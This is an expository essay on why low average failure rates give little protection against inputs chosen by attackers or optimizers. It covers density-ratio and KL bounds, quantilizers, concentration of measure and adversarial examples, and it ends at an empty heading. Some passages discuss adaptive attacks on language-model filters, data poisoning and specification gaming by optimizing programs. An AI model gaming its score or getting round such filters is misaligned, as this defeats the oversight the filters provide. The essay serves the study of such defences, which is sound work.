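# Why average failure rates say little about inputs chosen by attackers or optimizers

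## What a failure rate measures, and the argument that it fails for chosen inputs

A system's failure rate is the share of inputs it handles wrongly. A toll camera, for example, might misread one number plate in ten thousand. Any such rate depends on an assumption about which inputs the system will receive. The assumption tends to hold in ordinary use. It fails when a person or a program chooses inputs because of how the system will respond to them, and a system with an excellent record can then fail almost every time. Cryptographers, security engineers, algorithm theorists and machine-learning researchers have all encountered this problem, and their remedies differ considerably.

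The *reference distribution* P is the probability distribution over inputs under which someone states a failure rate. The *failure set* F is the set of inputs on which the system fails. The *failure rate* is p = P(F), the probability that an input drawn at random from P is in F. Whoever builds the system determines F, whoever uses it determines P, and the two can vary independently. *Good enough reliability models*, a blog post on software reliability, makes the same distinction in explaining that a user sees a fault only if a developer has made a coding mistake, the user's input triggers it, and the bad behaviour spreads far enough to become visible. So a program can contain a serious mistake for years and still have a failure rate of zero, because nobody's ordinary input triggers it.

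A *probabilistic specification* is a requirement of the form "the probability of failure is at most p". It is incomplete unless it states what the probability ranges over. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, writes such requirements as logical formulas whose truth depends explicitly on a dataset. "This classifier fails with probability at most 5%" is true of a test set when the classifier gets at most 5% of the items in that set wrong. The same classifier can therefore meet the requirement on one dataset and fail it on another.

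### Two systems with the same failure rate

The randomness behind a failure rate p can come from the draw of the input, from random choices the system makes, or from both. We can't tell which from p alone.

Suppose two systems accept the same million inputs, all equally likely. System A always fails on one input and never on any other. System B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given input, determined by fresh random numbers that nobody can see in advance. Both have a failure rate of 10⁻⁶. Testers who draw inputs at random could not tell them apart, since a thousand draws have about a 0.1% chance of producing a failure in either system.

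Someone who knows A's bad input can make A fail on every try. Every input is equally likely to make B fail, so against B the same person can only keep trying. The chance of at least one failure in k tries is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^k, or about 0.1% for a thousand tries and 63% for a million. After B fails once, the chance that it fails on the next try is still one in a million.

The function f(x) gives the probability that a system fails on input x, counting only the system's own random choices. For A, f is 1 at the bad input and 0 everywhere else. For B, f is 10⁻⁶ everywhere. The failure rate is the average of f under P, which is 10⁻⁶ for both systems. If a chooser replaces P with another distribution Q, the failure probability becomes the average of f under Q. The largest possible value of that average is the maximum of f, which is 1 for A and 10⁻⁶ for B.

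A specification can therefore bound the average of f or its maximum, and only a bound on the maximum holds whichever input the chooser picks. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) assigns to each starting state of a program the probability that the program ends up secure. The proof must then show that this probability reaches the required level for the actual starting state, without averaging over inputs. *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) gives a matching rule for repeated attempts. If each call to a piece of code breaks some property with probability at most δ, then any attacker limited to k calls breaks it with probability at most k·δ, whatever the attacker's own program looks like. For a thousand calls to B, the rule gives a bound of 0.1%, but it gives no useful bound for A because A's worst single call fails with certainty.

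B's protection holds only if the chooser picks the input without knowing the outcome of the random choice, whether or not that choice has already been made. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) gives the example of a cache that holds one of two memory pages and, after each miss, decides at random which one to keep. An *oblivious adversary*, who cannot see the random choices, gets n misses out of n requests with probability 1/2ⁿ. An adversary who can see the cache can make every request miss by always asking for the absent page.

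Experts have made this mistake. Michael Rabin published a lottery by which computer processes compete for a resource that only one can hold at a time. He claimed that a process competing in a round against m − 1 others would win with probability at least about 2/(3m), whatever order the processes ran in. Saias, in *Proving Probabilistic Correctness Statements*, showed that an adversary that controls the order can lock a process out. The adversary influences how many processes take part in a round, and can sometimes exploit lottery numbers left over from earlier rounds. Saias's general point is that each adversary produces its own probability distribution over runs of the algorithm, so a claim of high probability has to hold separately for every adversary the model allows.

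### Where inputs come from

In ordinary use, people supply inputs for reasons unrelated to which inputs fail, so the average failure rate is the right thing to measure. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that ruling out every bad input is typically neither feasible nor necessary, and that it is enough to make meeting one sufficiently improbable. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) takes a middle course and asks a classifier to withstand most small changes to an input instead of all of them, because training against the worst change can reduce ordinary performance too much. This standard is sensible when the changes come from rain or camera shake, but an attacker would look for the changes that the classifier doesn't withstand.

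Inputs can also come from an untargeted search, in which a tester or a program tries many inputs without knowing where the failures lie. If it never repeats an input, such a search finds System A's one bad input after about half a million tries on average, and a million at most. It finds a failure much sooner when there are many to find. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the security engineer Ross Anderson imagines a software product with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug in that time. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year can expect to find 10,000, but has only about a 1% chance of finding the attacker's bug. Anderson gives these figures as 100,000 and 10%, which don't follow from the rates he assumes.

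An optimizer searches for inputs that score well on some objective. Suppose System A is an automatic checker of engineering designs, and its only error is giving full marks to one worthless design. A program that adjusts designs to raise their marks may well settle on that design, even though nobody wanted the checker to fail.

An *adaptive attacker* chooses the next input after seeing how the system is built or how it answered earlier inputs. According to *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks "shows little" until an independent attacker has adapted to the defence. The text-based defence tested in that paper did only modestly worse against an adaptive attacker, but the fixed set alone could not have shown this.

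Search, optimization and attack are all forms of *selection*, meaning any process that picks inputs by a criterion related to failure, with or without intent to harm.

### Why selection is not ordinary distribution shift

This problem resembles one familiar to machine-learning engineers, distribution shift, in which a system can do badly when its inputs change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that is shown a picture of a fish. The standard treatment is to collect inputs from the new distribution, measure the failure rate again, and retrain if necessary.

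The treatment works because the new distribution does not change when the engineers respond to it. Suppose System A's customers change their habits and use only half of the million inputs, all equally often. The failure rate either doubles to two in a million or drops to zero, depending on which half they use. Suppose the engineers then revise A in a way that fixes the old bad input but makes A fail on a different one. The customers keep using the same inputs, whereas an attacker switches to the new bad one. Under selection, the distribution Q depends on the system, so Q measured before the repair may not describe the inputs the repaired system will face.

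*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats changes in the input distribution and adaptive adversaries as separate problems. It certifies a limit on how often a language model used as a filter misses an attack, and the certificate holds for independent draws from the calibration distribution. Among its limitations, the paper lists changes in the mix of attacks, the users or the filtering model, any of which can invalidate the certificate. It lists adaptive adversaries separately, even though the calibration data already contain malicious examples. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) also treats shifted distributions and strategically selected data as separate threats to a learned model.

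Including attackers in the reference distribution would require a probability for each thing they might do. Kawamoto does not assign these probabilities. His model gives probabilities to the items within a dataset but not to the datasets themselves. He argues that we usually have no prior knowledge of how malicious inputs are distributed, so we must reason about the worst case.

A high failure rate on randomly drawn attacks is still informative when attackers choose their inputs. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, computes deterministic bounds for each prompt and draws the prompts at random from a specified distribution, so the only randomness in its final guarantee comes from the sampling. On a privacy test with 300 sampled prompts, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models. An attacker who can choose inputs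 can do at least that well, because drawing at random from the same distribution is always an option. A low rate from the same procedure would be less informative, because an attacker could raise it by choosing inputs.

### The argument in four premises

The contrast with random faults goes back at least to *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995), which is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that machines use to identify users and authorize payments. Ordinary engineering deals with what the paper calls Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. A network controlled by an opponent is Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, adds that the adversary makes things fail "again and again".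 The repetition matters as much as the timing, and it distinguishes System A from System B.

In one of their cases, a British bank wanted its cash machines to work while the central computer was busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder wrote another customer's account number onto his own card, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other customer's money. Honest customers do not re-encode their cards, so no record of ordinary withdrawals, however long, would have exposed the flaw. The thief taught the trick to others, and after at least two criminal trials the bank moved to fully online processing.

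Everything the thief needed can be set out as four premises:

1. A fixed, non-empty failure set exists. Some cards fooled the machine every time.
2. The chooser can supply any input. The thief had an encoder.
3. The chooser can find a member of the failure set. He worked out which alteration to make.
4. The chooser's goal leads there. He wanted the money.

If all four premises hold, the system fails with near certainty. The failure rate p does not appear in the premises, so the conclusion holds whether p is one in a million or one in a trillion, as long as at least one input causes a failure. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes the related point that an input distribution can make an input unlikely but cannot prevent it from occurring.

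The number p still has some bearing on premise 3, because a blind search that draws from P needs about 1/p tries on average to find a failure. How much this matters depends on how much better than blind search the chooser can do, for example by reading the code or learning from earlier answers. Anderson and Needham report that a flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had co-written, for seventeen. Experts can therefore take a long time to find a member of the failure set, but anyone can use it once it has been published.

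Security people often compress the argument into the slogan that attackers need just one vulnerability, while defenders need to be perfect. The essay *The worst truism in information security* objects that this makes anything short of perfection sound worthless. The objection is fair against the slogan, but the four premises do not imply the slogan, because eliminating every failing input is only one way to block the conclusion. The bank could have encrypted the account number together with the PIN, as later interbank standards call for, which would have made the thief's encoder useless for this fraud.

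Every kind of guarantee that holds against chosen inputs either drops one of the premises or promises something different. System B has no fixed failure set, and neither does a hash table that picks its hash function at random. Smoothed analysis assumes that a little noise disturbs whatever the chooser supplies, so the chooser lacks exact control. Cryptographic definitions, and measures of security by attacker effort, allow a fixed failure set but rely on its members taking too much effort to find. Models with several types of attacker assign probabilities to what the attackers want, so the fourth premise holds only some of the time. Online learning keeps all four premises but guarantees only that the learner's total loss will not be much greater than that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight, even if the learner fails often.

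## How far selection can raise a failure probability

The argument's third premise, that the chooser can find a failing input, can hold to different degrees. The chooser may know the whole failure set, have a few hints about it, or know nothing about it. If we can limit how far the chooser's distribution Q departs from the reference distribution P, we can calculate the highest failure probability the chooser can reach. This maximum depends heavily on the kind of limit we have.

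### A cap on every density ratio

Suppose a chooser draws k inputs independently from P, tests them in private, and submits a failing one if there is one. The chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as for k tries against System B, and is never more than k·p. For p = 10⁻⁶ and 148 draws it comes to about 1.5 in 10,000. (The reason for the odd number will appear shortly.)

Picking among the k draws by some other criterion can't beat this. An input x has to turn up among the draws before anyone can submit it, and that happens with probability at most k·P(x), so Q(x) ≤ k·P(x) for every x. The quantity Q(x)/P(x) is the *density ratio*, which measures how many times more likely an input is under the chooser's distribution than under the reference distribution. If the ratio is at most L everywhere, we can add up over the failing inputs:

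Q(F) = Σ Q(x) ≤ L · Σ P(x) = L·p, with both sums over x in F.

The chooser can reach this bound whenever L·p is at most 1, by making every failing input L times as likely and all the others less likely. System A from the previous section has one bad input, which normally occurs once in a million inputs. To make the system fail every time, the chooser has to send that input every time, so L must be a million.

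The bound holds whatever the chooser knows, but applying it requires a reason to believe in the cap, since a person who can type in any input has no such limit. The reason might be that the chooser is limited to k samples, or that the input includes noise the chooser cannot remove. Some versions of smoothed analysis call a chooser under such a cap a smooth adversary.

### A cap on the average

Often we can limit only the average departure from P. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), the average under Q of the logarithm of the density ratio:

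D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

To bound the failure probability, write s for Q(F) and sort the inputs into two groups, failing and not failing. Merging inputs into groups can only lower the divergence, by a standard result called the log-sum inequality, so a cap of D nats implies

s·ln(s/p) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.

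*Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015), a paper on finding groups within networks, uses this step to extend a result about idealized random networks to networks that deviate from the ideal.

Expanding the logarithms turns the left side into s·ln(1/p) + (1 − s)·ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(s), where h(s) = −s·ln s − (1 − s)·ln(1 − s) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability s. The middle term is never negative, and h(s) is never more than ln 2, its value for a fair coin. Dropping the first and replacing the second by its maximum gives

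Q(F) ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) states the bound in this form, with the names of the two distributions swapped. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) replaces ln 2 by ln(2 − p), which makes almost no difference when failures are rare.

Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ and the budget is 5 nats. If the budget limits the log density ratio at every input, the density ratio is at most e⁵, or about 148, and the failure probability is at most 1.5 in 10,000. If it limits only the average log density ratio, the bound is (5 + 0.69)/13.8, or about 0.41.

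A chooser can come within a fraction of a percentage point of the larger figure by sending a failing input 41% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise. The failing inputs are then about 411,000 times as likely as under P, a log ratio of 12.9, and the ordinary inputs are slightly less likely, with a log ratio of about −0.5. The average log ratio over the inputs he sends is 5. A cap on the average allows such a large ratio for failing inputs because he sends ordinary inputs most of the time, whereas a cap on every ratio would forbid it.

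A cap on the average ratio itself, rather than on its logarithm, falls between the two. If that average is at most L, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Q(F) ≤ √(L·p), or about 1.2% in our example. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) derives bounds of this kind for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that ranges from the average log ratio to the largest log ratio.

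The highest failure probability under each cap, for three failure rates, is approximately:

| Cap, with averages taken under Q | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻⁹ | p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ratio at most 148 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average ratio at most 148 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average log ratio at most 5 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Under the last cap, making the average failure rate a million times lower only halves the highest failure probability the chooser can reach. To keep that probability to 1%, the engineers would need an average failure rate of about 10⁻²²⁰, which no amount of testing could confirm. Under a cap on every ratio, an average failure rate of one in 15,000 would be enough.

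*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) studies how many examples a learner needs to stay accurate under every distribution within a given distance of the training distribution. It proves a general result about how the highest failure probability under these distributions falls as p, the failure probability under the training distribution, shrinks. Under a KL cap of D nats, it falls only as fast as D/ln(1/p), far more slowly than under any fixed cap on the average of a higher power of the ratio between the new and training probabilities. The paper suggests that learning under a KL cap may therefore need a number of examples that grows faster than any polynomial as the accuracy requirement tightens, but it leaves the exact rate open.

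### What a few answers are worth

An attacker or optimizer who can query a system gains an advantage because the input they choose can depend on the system's answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies the same dependence in statistics. An analyst sets aside part of her data, called a holdout set, to check her conclusions. For any question she fixes in advance, only a tiny fraction of possible holdout sets would mislead her. But she usually chooses each new question after seeing the result of the last one, so her later questions depend on the data that is supposed to test them.

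Dwork and colleagues measure the dependence between question and data by *max-information*. It is at most k bits if seeing the output of the earlier analyses never makes any particular dataset more than 2^k times as likely as it was before. This again caps every density ratio, here between the actual distribution of question and data and the one in which they are independent. As with the bound L·p, their theorem limits the probability of a bad event to 2^k times what it would be under independence, plus a slack term for the small chance that the output reveals more than k bits.

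When the analyst gets only yes/no answers, a simpler argument gives a bound with no slack term. After k answers there are at most 2^k possible transcripts, and each leads to one next question. If each of those questions, fixed in advance, would go wrong with probability at most β, then the one she ends up asking goes wrong with probability at most 2^k·β. Twenty answers allow 1,048,576 transcripts, so if β is one in a million, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

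Suppose a manufacturer numbers System A's inputs from one to a million and picks the bad one at random for each unit it sells. Any input we name in advance will fail on one unit in a million. Someone who can find out whether a unit's bad input is numbered above 500,000, and keep halving the range this way, has about a thousand candidates left after ten steps and one after twenty. Few products would reveal this information directly, but response times, error messages and confidence scores can all reveal part of it.

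An answer that the chooser could have predicted gives him much less than one bit of information. If he submits 1,000 inputs to a filter and at most one reply differs from "rejected", there are only 1,001 possible transcripts, which is about ten bits. A one-in-a-million guarantee then weakens to about one in a thousand. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, an algorithm that can answer many questions about a holdout set as long as few of the answers are surprising. They also prove that max-information adds up across successive analyses, even when each depends on earlier results, so a system's owner can keep a running total of the information leaked.

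The measure of dependence has to limit the worst case. Mutual information, the more familiar measure, is a KL divergence, so it limits only an average, and a rare event can still become much more likely. With five bits of max-information and no slack, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 32 in a million. With five bits of mutual information, it can reach about one in eight, according to a formula from Dwork and colleagues.

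This assumes that the bad input differs from copy to copy. If every copy has the same bad input, one person can ask his own copy twenty questions and publish what he finds for everyone else.

### The information cost of a failure

To make failure certain, the chooser must depart from P by at least ln(1/p) nats, as setting s = 1 in the two-group inequality shows. The chooser can reach this minimum by drawing from P and keeping only the failing inputs, since each of them then becomes 1/p times as likely. The minimum is 13.8 nats for a failure rate of one in a million and 27.6 nats for one in a trillion.

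A system can become very safe against accidents without becoming much harder to attack, because the information needed to select a failing input grows only logarithmically as the failure rate falls. Imagine a gate with six independent checks, each of which wrongly passes a tenth of bad items. An accidental bad item gets through all six with probability 10⁻⁶, and adding six more checks lowers that to 10⁻¹². Each new check divides the failure rate by ten but adds only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the information needed.

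Suppose an attacker can see which check stopped his item and can change the feature that check examines without affecting the others. He needs about ten attempts per check, so about 60 for the first gate and 120 for the second. Guessing at random would take about a million attempts against the first gate and a trillion against the second.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained a filter to stop a language model from producing harmful passages. The filter lowered the rate of harmful output from 2.5% to 0.003%, and further training on examples that people had designed to fool it lowered the rate to 0.002%. The failure rate fell more than a thousandfold overall, but the selection needed to produce a failure, measured as the negative natural log of that rate, rose less than threefold, from 3.7 to 10.8 nats. The last round of training contributed only 0.4 nats of that increase.

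The number of nats measures how strongly the chosen input must depend on the failure set, not how much time or skill an attacker needs to discover that dependence. If the gate had reported only "accepted" or "refused", the attacker could not have worked on one check at a time, and his search might have taken close to a million attempts. A low number of nats therefore doesn't prove that an attack is easy, but it does mean that a tiny p alone is weak evidence that the attack is hard.

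### Staying under the cap by design

The bounds so far limit what a chooser can do to a system. A designer can also build such a bound into a program that chooses actions. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a program of this kind called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution over actions that the designer trusts, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its probability under the trusted distribution.

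No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. By the same addition that gave L·p, the expected value of any cost that is never negative therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces Taylor's work, gives two examples: choosing from the top 10% of actions can raise expected cost at most tenfold, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. At the 1% setting, a disaster that happens once in a million decisions under the trusted distribution would happen at most once in ten thousand. One can build such a program by drawing actions from the trusted distribution until one falls in the top 1%, which takes a hundred draws on average.

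The quantilizer's main attraction is that its guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is. The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains why other compromises between imitation and optimization lack this guarantee. Suppose a program subtracts a penalty for improbability from each action's score, then takes the action with the highest total. It settles on a single action, which may carry all the hidden cost. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer gets the highest expected score of all strategies with a given cap on the density ratio. A penalty on the average log ratio, which developers commonly use when they tune language models against a learned reward, gives only the weaker kind of bound in the last row of the table.

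*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an action's true performance into the score available to the program and a hidden remainder, and assumes that the remainder is not too negative on average under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee available if actions can be much worse than their scores suggest but only slightly better. If they can also be much better, the guarantee disappears and only exact imitation of the human is safe. Rare enormous benefits may have been offsetting rare enormous harms in the human's behaviour, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and discard the benefits.

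Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks whose scores were deliberately flawed. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the program that maximized this score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer using the top 1% did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments used approximate quantilizers trained on limited demonstrations, so they test the method's practicality more than the theorem.

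Repetition also weakens the bound, as MIRI notes. A program that makes ten decisions in a row, each from the top tenth, can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as before, which leaves no useful bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids some of this by assuming that the unknown penalty enters the reward step by step instead of taking an arbitrary form. The post then gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

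### A reference distribution that covers every describable chooser

The trouble comes from inputs that P makes too unlikely, but in theory there is a P that makes no relevant input too unlikely. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, consider the *universal distribution*, which gives an input x the weight m(x) = 2^−K(x). K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A list of a million zeros gets a large weight because a short program prints it, while a list of a million coin flips almost always gets a tiny one.

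For any distribution Q whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, there is a constant c such that Q(x) ≤ c·m(x) for every x, where m is the universal distribution. This caps the density ratio at L = c, and such a cap exists for every chooser whose behaviour a program can describe. The constant grows exponentially with the length of the shortest such description, so a 100-bit description gives a cap of roughly 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

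Li and Vitanyi apply this to running times. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes on the order of n·log n steps for n items in random order, but simple versions take on the order of n² steps if the list is already sorted. Sorted lists are a vanishing fraction of all lists, so they hardly affect the usual average. But they are easy to describe, so m gives them a large weight, and the average under m grows like n².

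The proof works for any algorithm that always halts. Given an input length, a short program can run the algorithm on every input of that length and pick the first one that takes the longest. The distribution that always supplies this slowest input is therefore one of those that m covers, so the average time under m is at least 1/c times the worst-case time. The average can't exceed the worst case, so the two grow at the same rate. The constant c does not depend on the input length, but it may be large enough to make the lower bound useless for inputs of practical size.

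Li and Vitanyi conclude that worst-case analysis deserves more weight in practice than it often gets. Real inputs tend to come from processes that a program could describe, and such processes favour regular inputs over random ones. For example, people give sorting programs lists that are already sorted, even when no attacker is involved.

Nobody can calculate failure rates under m, however, because no program can compute K(x) for every input. We can estimate m(x) by running more programs for longer, and the estimate rises each time a shorter program prints x. But we can never be sure that it has stopped rising, because a shorter program may still be running and no general test can tell whether it will finish. We could also sample inputs by feeding coin flips to a computer as a program. This produces outputs with roughly the right weights, but some of the programs run forever, and we can't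 always tell which ones.

Li and Vitanyi left open whether a distribution computable in reasonable time could play the same role for a restricted class of algorithms. In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) study a version of m that counts only programs that finish within a time limit. They show that this version is universal among distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, if certain computational problems are as hard as researchers suspect.

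## Why a small set of failures lies close to most inputs

Some attackers must start from an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and can change it only a little, perhaps too little for a person to notice. An *adversarial example* is an input altered in this way that the classifier gets wrong. The restriction weakens the argument's second premise, but when failures are rare it often matters less than their rarity suggests, because in spaces with thousands of dimensions even rare failures are often close to most photographs.

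### How noise spreads in many dimensions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 1, and we add to each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.1. Each draw adds 0.01 on average to the squared distance, so the noisy copy is about √30.72, or 5.54, from the original. Nearly all noisy copies are close to this distance, because the many independent draws average out.

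Along any one fixed direction, the noise moves the image by an amount with standard deviation 0.1, however many dimensions there are. So 99% of the noisy copies move less than 0.23 in that direction, even though they are about 5.54 away overall. A flat boundary that cuts off the other 1% therefore passes only 0.23 from the original image. Most noisy copies are also near the boundary, since they differ from the original by only about 0.1 in the direction perpendicular to it.

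In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds a modest share of the probability, such as 1%, is close to most points relative to the typical distance between points. This property is called *concentration of measure*, and a small set of failures that lies close to most inputs is an example of it.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the rule for a linear model, whose decision boundary is flat. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the image to the nearest error is

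distance = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For μ = 1% this value is −2.33, which gives the distance of 0.23, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The number of dimensions affects only how far away the noisy copies are. In three dimensions they would be about 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error.

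Lowering the error rate μ increases the distance to the nearest error very slowly. At one error in a million noisy copies, the nearest error is 0.48 away, and at one in a trillion, it is 0.70 away. The distance grows roughly as the square root of ln(1/μ), which the previous section gave as the information a failure requires.

### How closely real networks follow the formula

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of the noisy copies wrong. They then looked for the nearest error using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to what the formula for a linear model predicts from the noise level,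 whether the network was trained normally or on noisy images.

A network trained on adversarial examples departed furthest from the line, with errors farther away than predicted. Adversarial training made another network, which classified handwritten digits, more resistant to small changes but no more accurate in noise. Single pictures can also depart from the formula. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, so the formula puts the nearest such error at 0.246. The search found one at 0.189, and it found an error at 0.024 when any wrong label was allowed.

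No theorem guarantees the formula for a curved boundary, since the errors could all lie outside a large ball around the original image. But for the noisy copies, the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* gives a bound. If a set has probability μ < 1/2 under the noise, the median distance from a noisy copy to the set is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). The median equals this bound when the set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The inequality requires only that the points follow a Gaussian distribution, so it holds for any classifier. For example, if a network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies have an error within about 0.23.

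Ford and colleagues found that five models were close to this limit. To increase the typical distance from a noisy image to the nearest image it gets wrong, a model at the limit must make fewer errors on noisy images.

### Spheres, cubes and photographs

Tests on random inputs can miss these errors completely. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish between points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A gradient search restricted to the spheres still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

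Gilmer and colleagues also proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n for any model with error rate μ on the inner sphere, where n is the number of dimensions. If the network's true error rate was one in ten million, the nearest error would have been at most about 0.23 away on average, however the errors were arranged. A simpler network suited to the task learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data, so it had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million examples, it did have them, despite an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰.

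Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, extended the argument to classifiers that make no errors on the original data. They consider images as points in a cube, with every number between 0 and 1, and count any nearby point with a different label as an adversarial example. Take a class whose probability density never exceeds U, and suppose the classifier assigns that class at most half of the cube. A random member of the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

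1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and more than 99% of its members are within distance 1 of a different label. By comparison, the diagonal of the cube is about 55 for images of 3,072 numbers.

The weak point is U, because photographs of one kind of object occupy a tiny part of the cube. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the volume of that part. (They also corrected the exponent in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, and the formula above uses the correction.) They added flipped, cropped and filtered copies of the photographs to each class, then measured the smallest box around the class aligned with its main directions of variation. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−2.91n),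 with n = 27,648. The volumes are rough, since altered copies are not a faithful sample of a class. But if they are roughly right, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 160, close to the cube's diagonal of 166.

Pal and colleagues had already shown that robust classifiers can exist when each class is confined to a small enough region and the classes are far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could not test how far apart the classes were, so they attacked 192 trained networks instead. When they raised the resolution from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of images fell by a factor of about six on one dataset and more than twenty on another, even for the most robust network at each resolution. The total distance between the original and altered images still grew, by factors of roughly 2.7 and 1.3, because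 the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. It would have grown by a factor of 6.25 if the change per pixel had stayed the same.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of neural networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) addresses random convolutional networks instead of every possible classifier, but random networks may differ from trained ones. The objection about photographs does not affect the Gaussian inequality for noisy copies, because the experimenter adds the noise and knows its distribution. It does mean that nobody has proved that unaltered photographs must be close to errors. The evidence that they are close comes from searches that found errors nearby.

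### Finding the nearby failure

Concentration shows that a nearby failure exists, but the third premise requires the attacker to find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm for finding one when an input has n independent components and distance is the number of components changed. If the failure set has probability at least ε, the algorithm starts from a random input and reaches a failure with probability at least 1 − δ by changing on the order of √(n·ln(1/(εδ))) components. It goes through the components in order and changes one when doing so would sufficiently raise the chance of ending in the failure set, given the choices already made.

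The algorithm must be able to sample from the input distribution and check whether any given input is a failure. Its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, so a very low failure rate still slows it down. The attacker also has to choose queries based on the results of earlier ones. Etesami and colleagues prove that, in general, a search needs exponentially many queries if it fixes them all in advance or if it queries only inputs close to the starting point.

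The theorem does not cover photographs, because their pixels are not independent. It applies more directly to training data, which people often model as independent draws. Suppose a learning algorithm produces a classifier with a particular defect on 1% of random training sets. An attacker who can replace on the order of √m of the m examples can make that defect nearly certain, even if every replacement has a correct label.

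### Turning the formula into a guarantee

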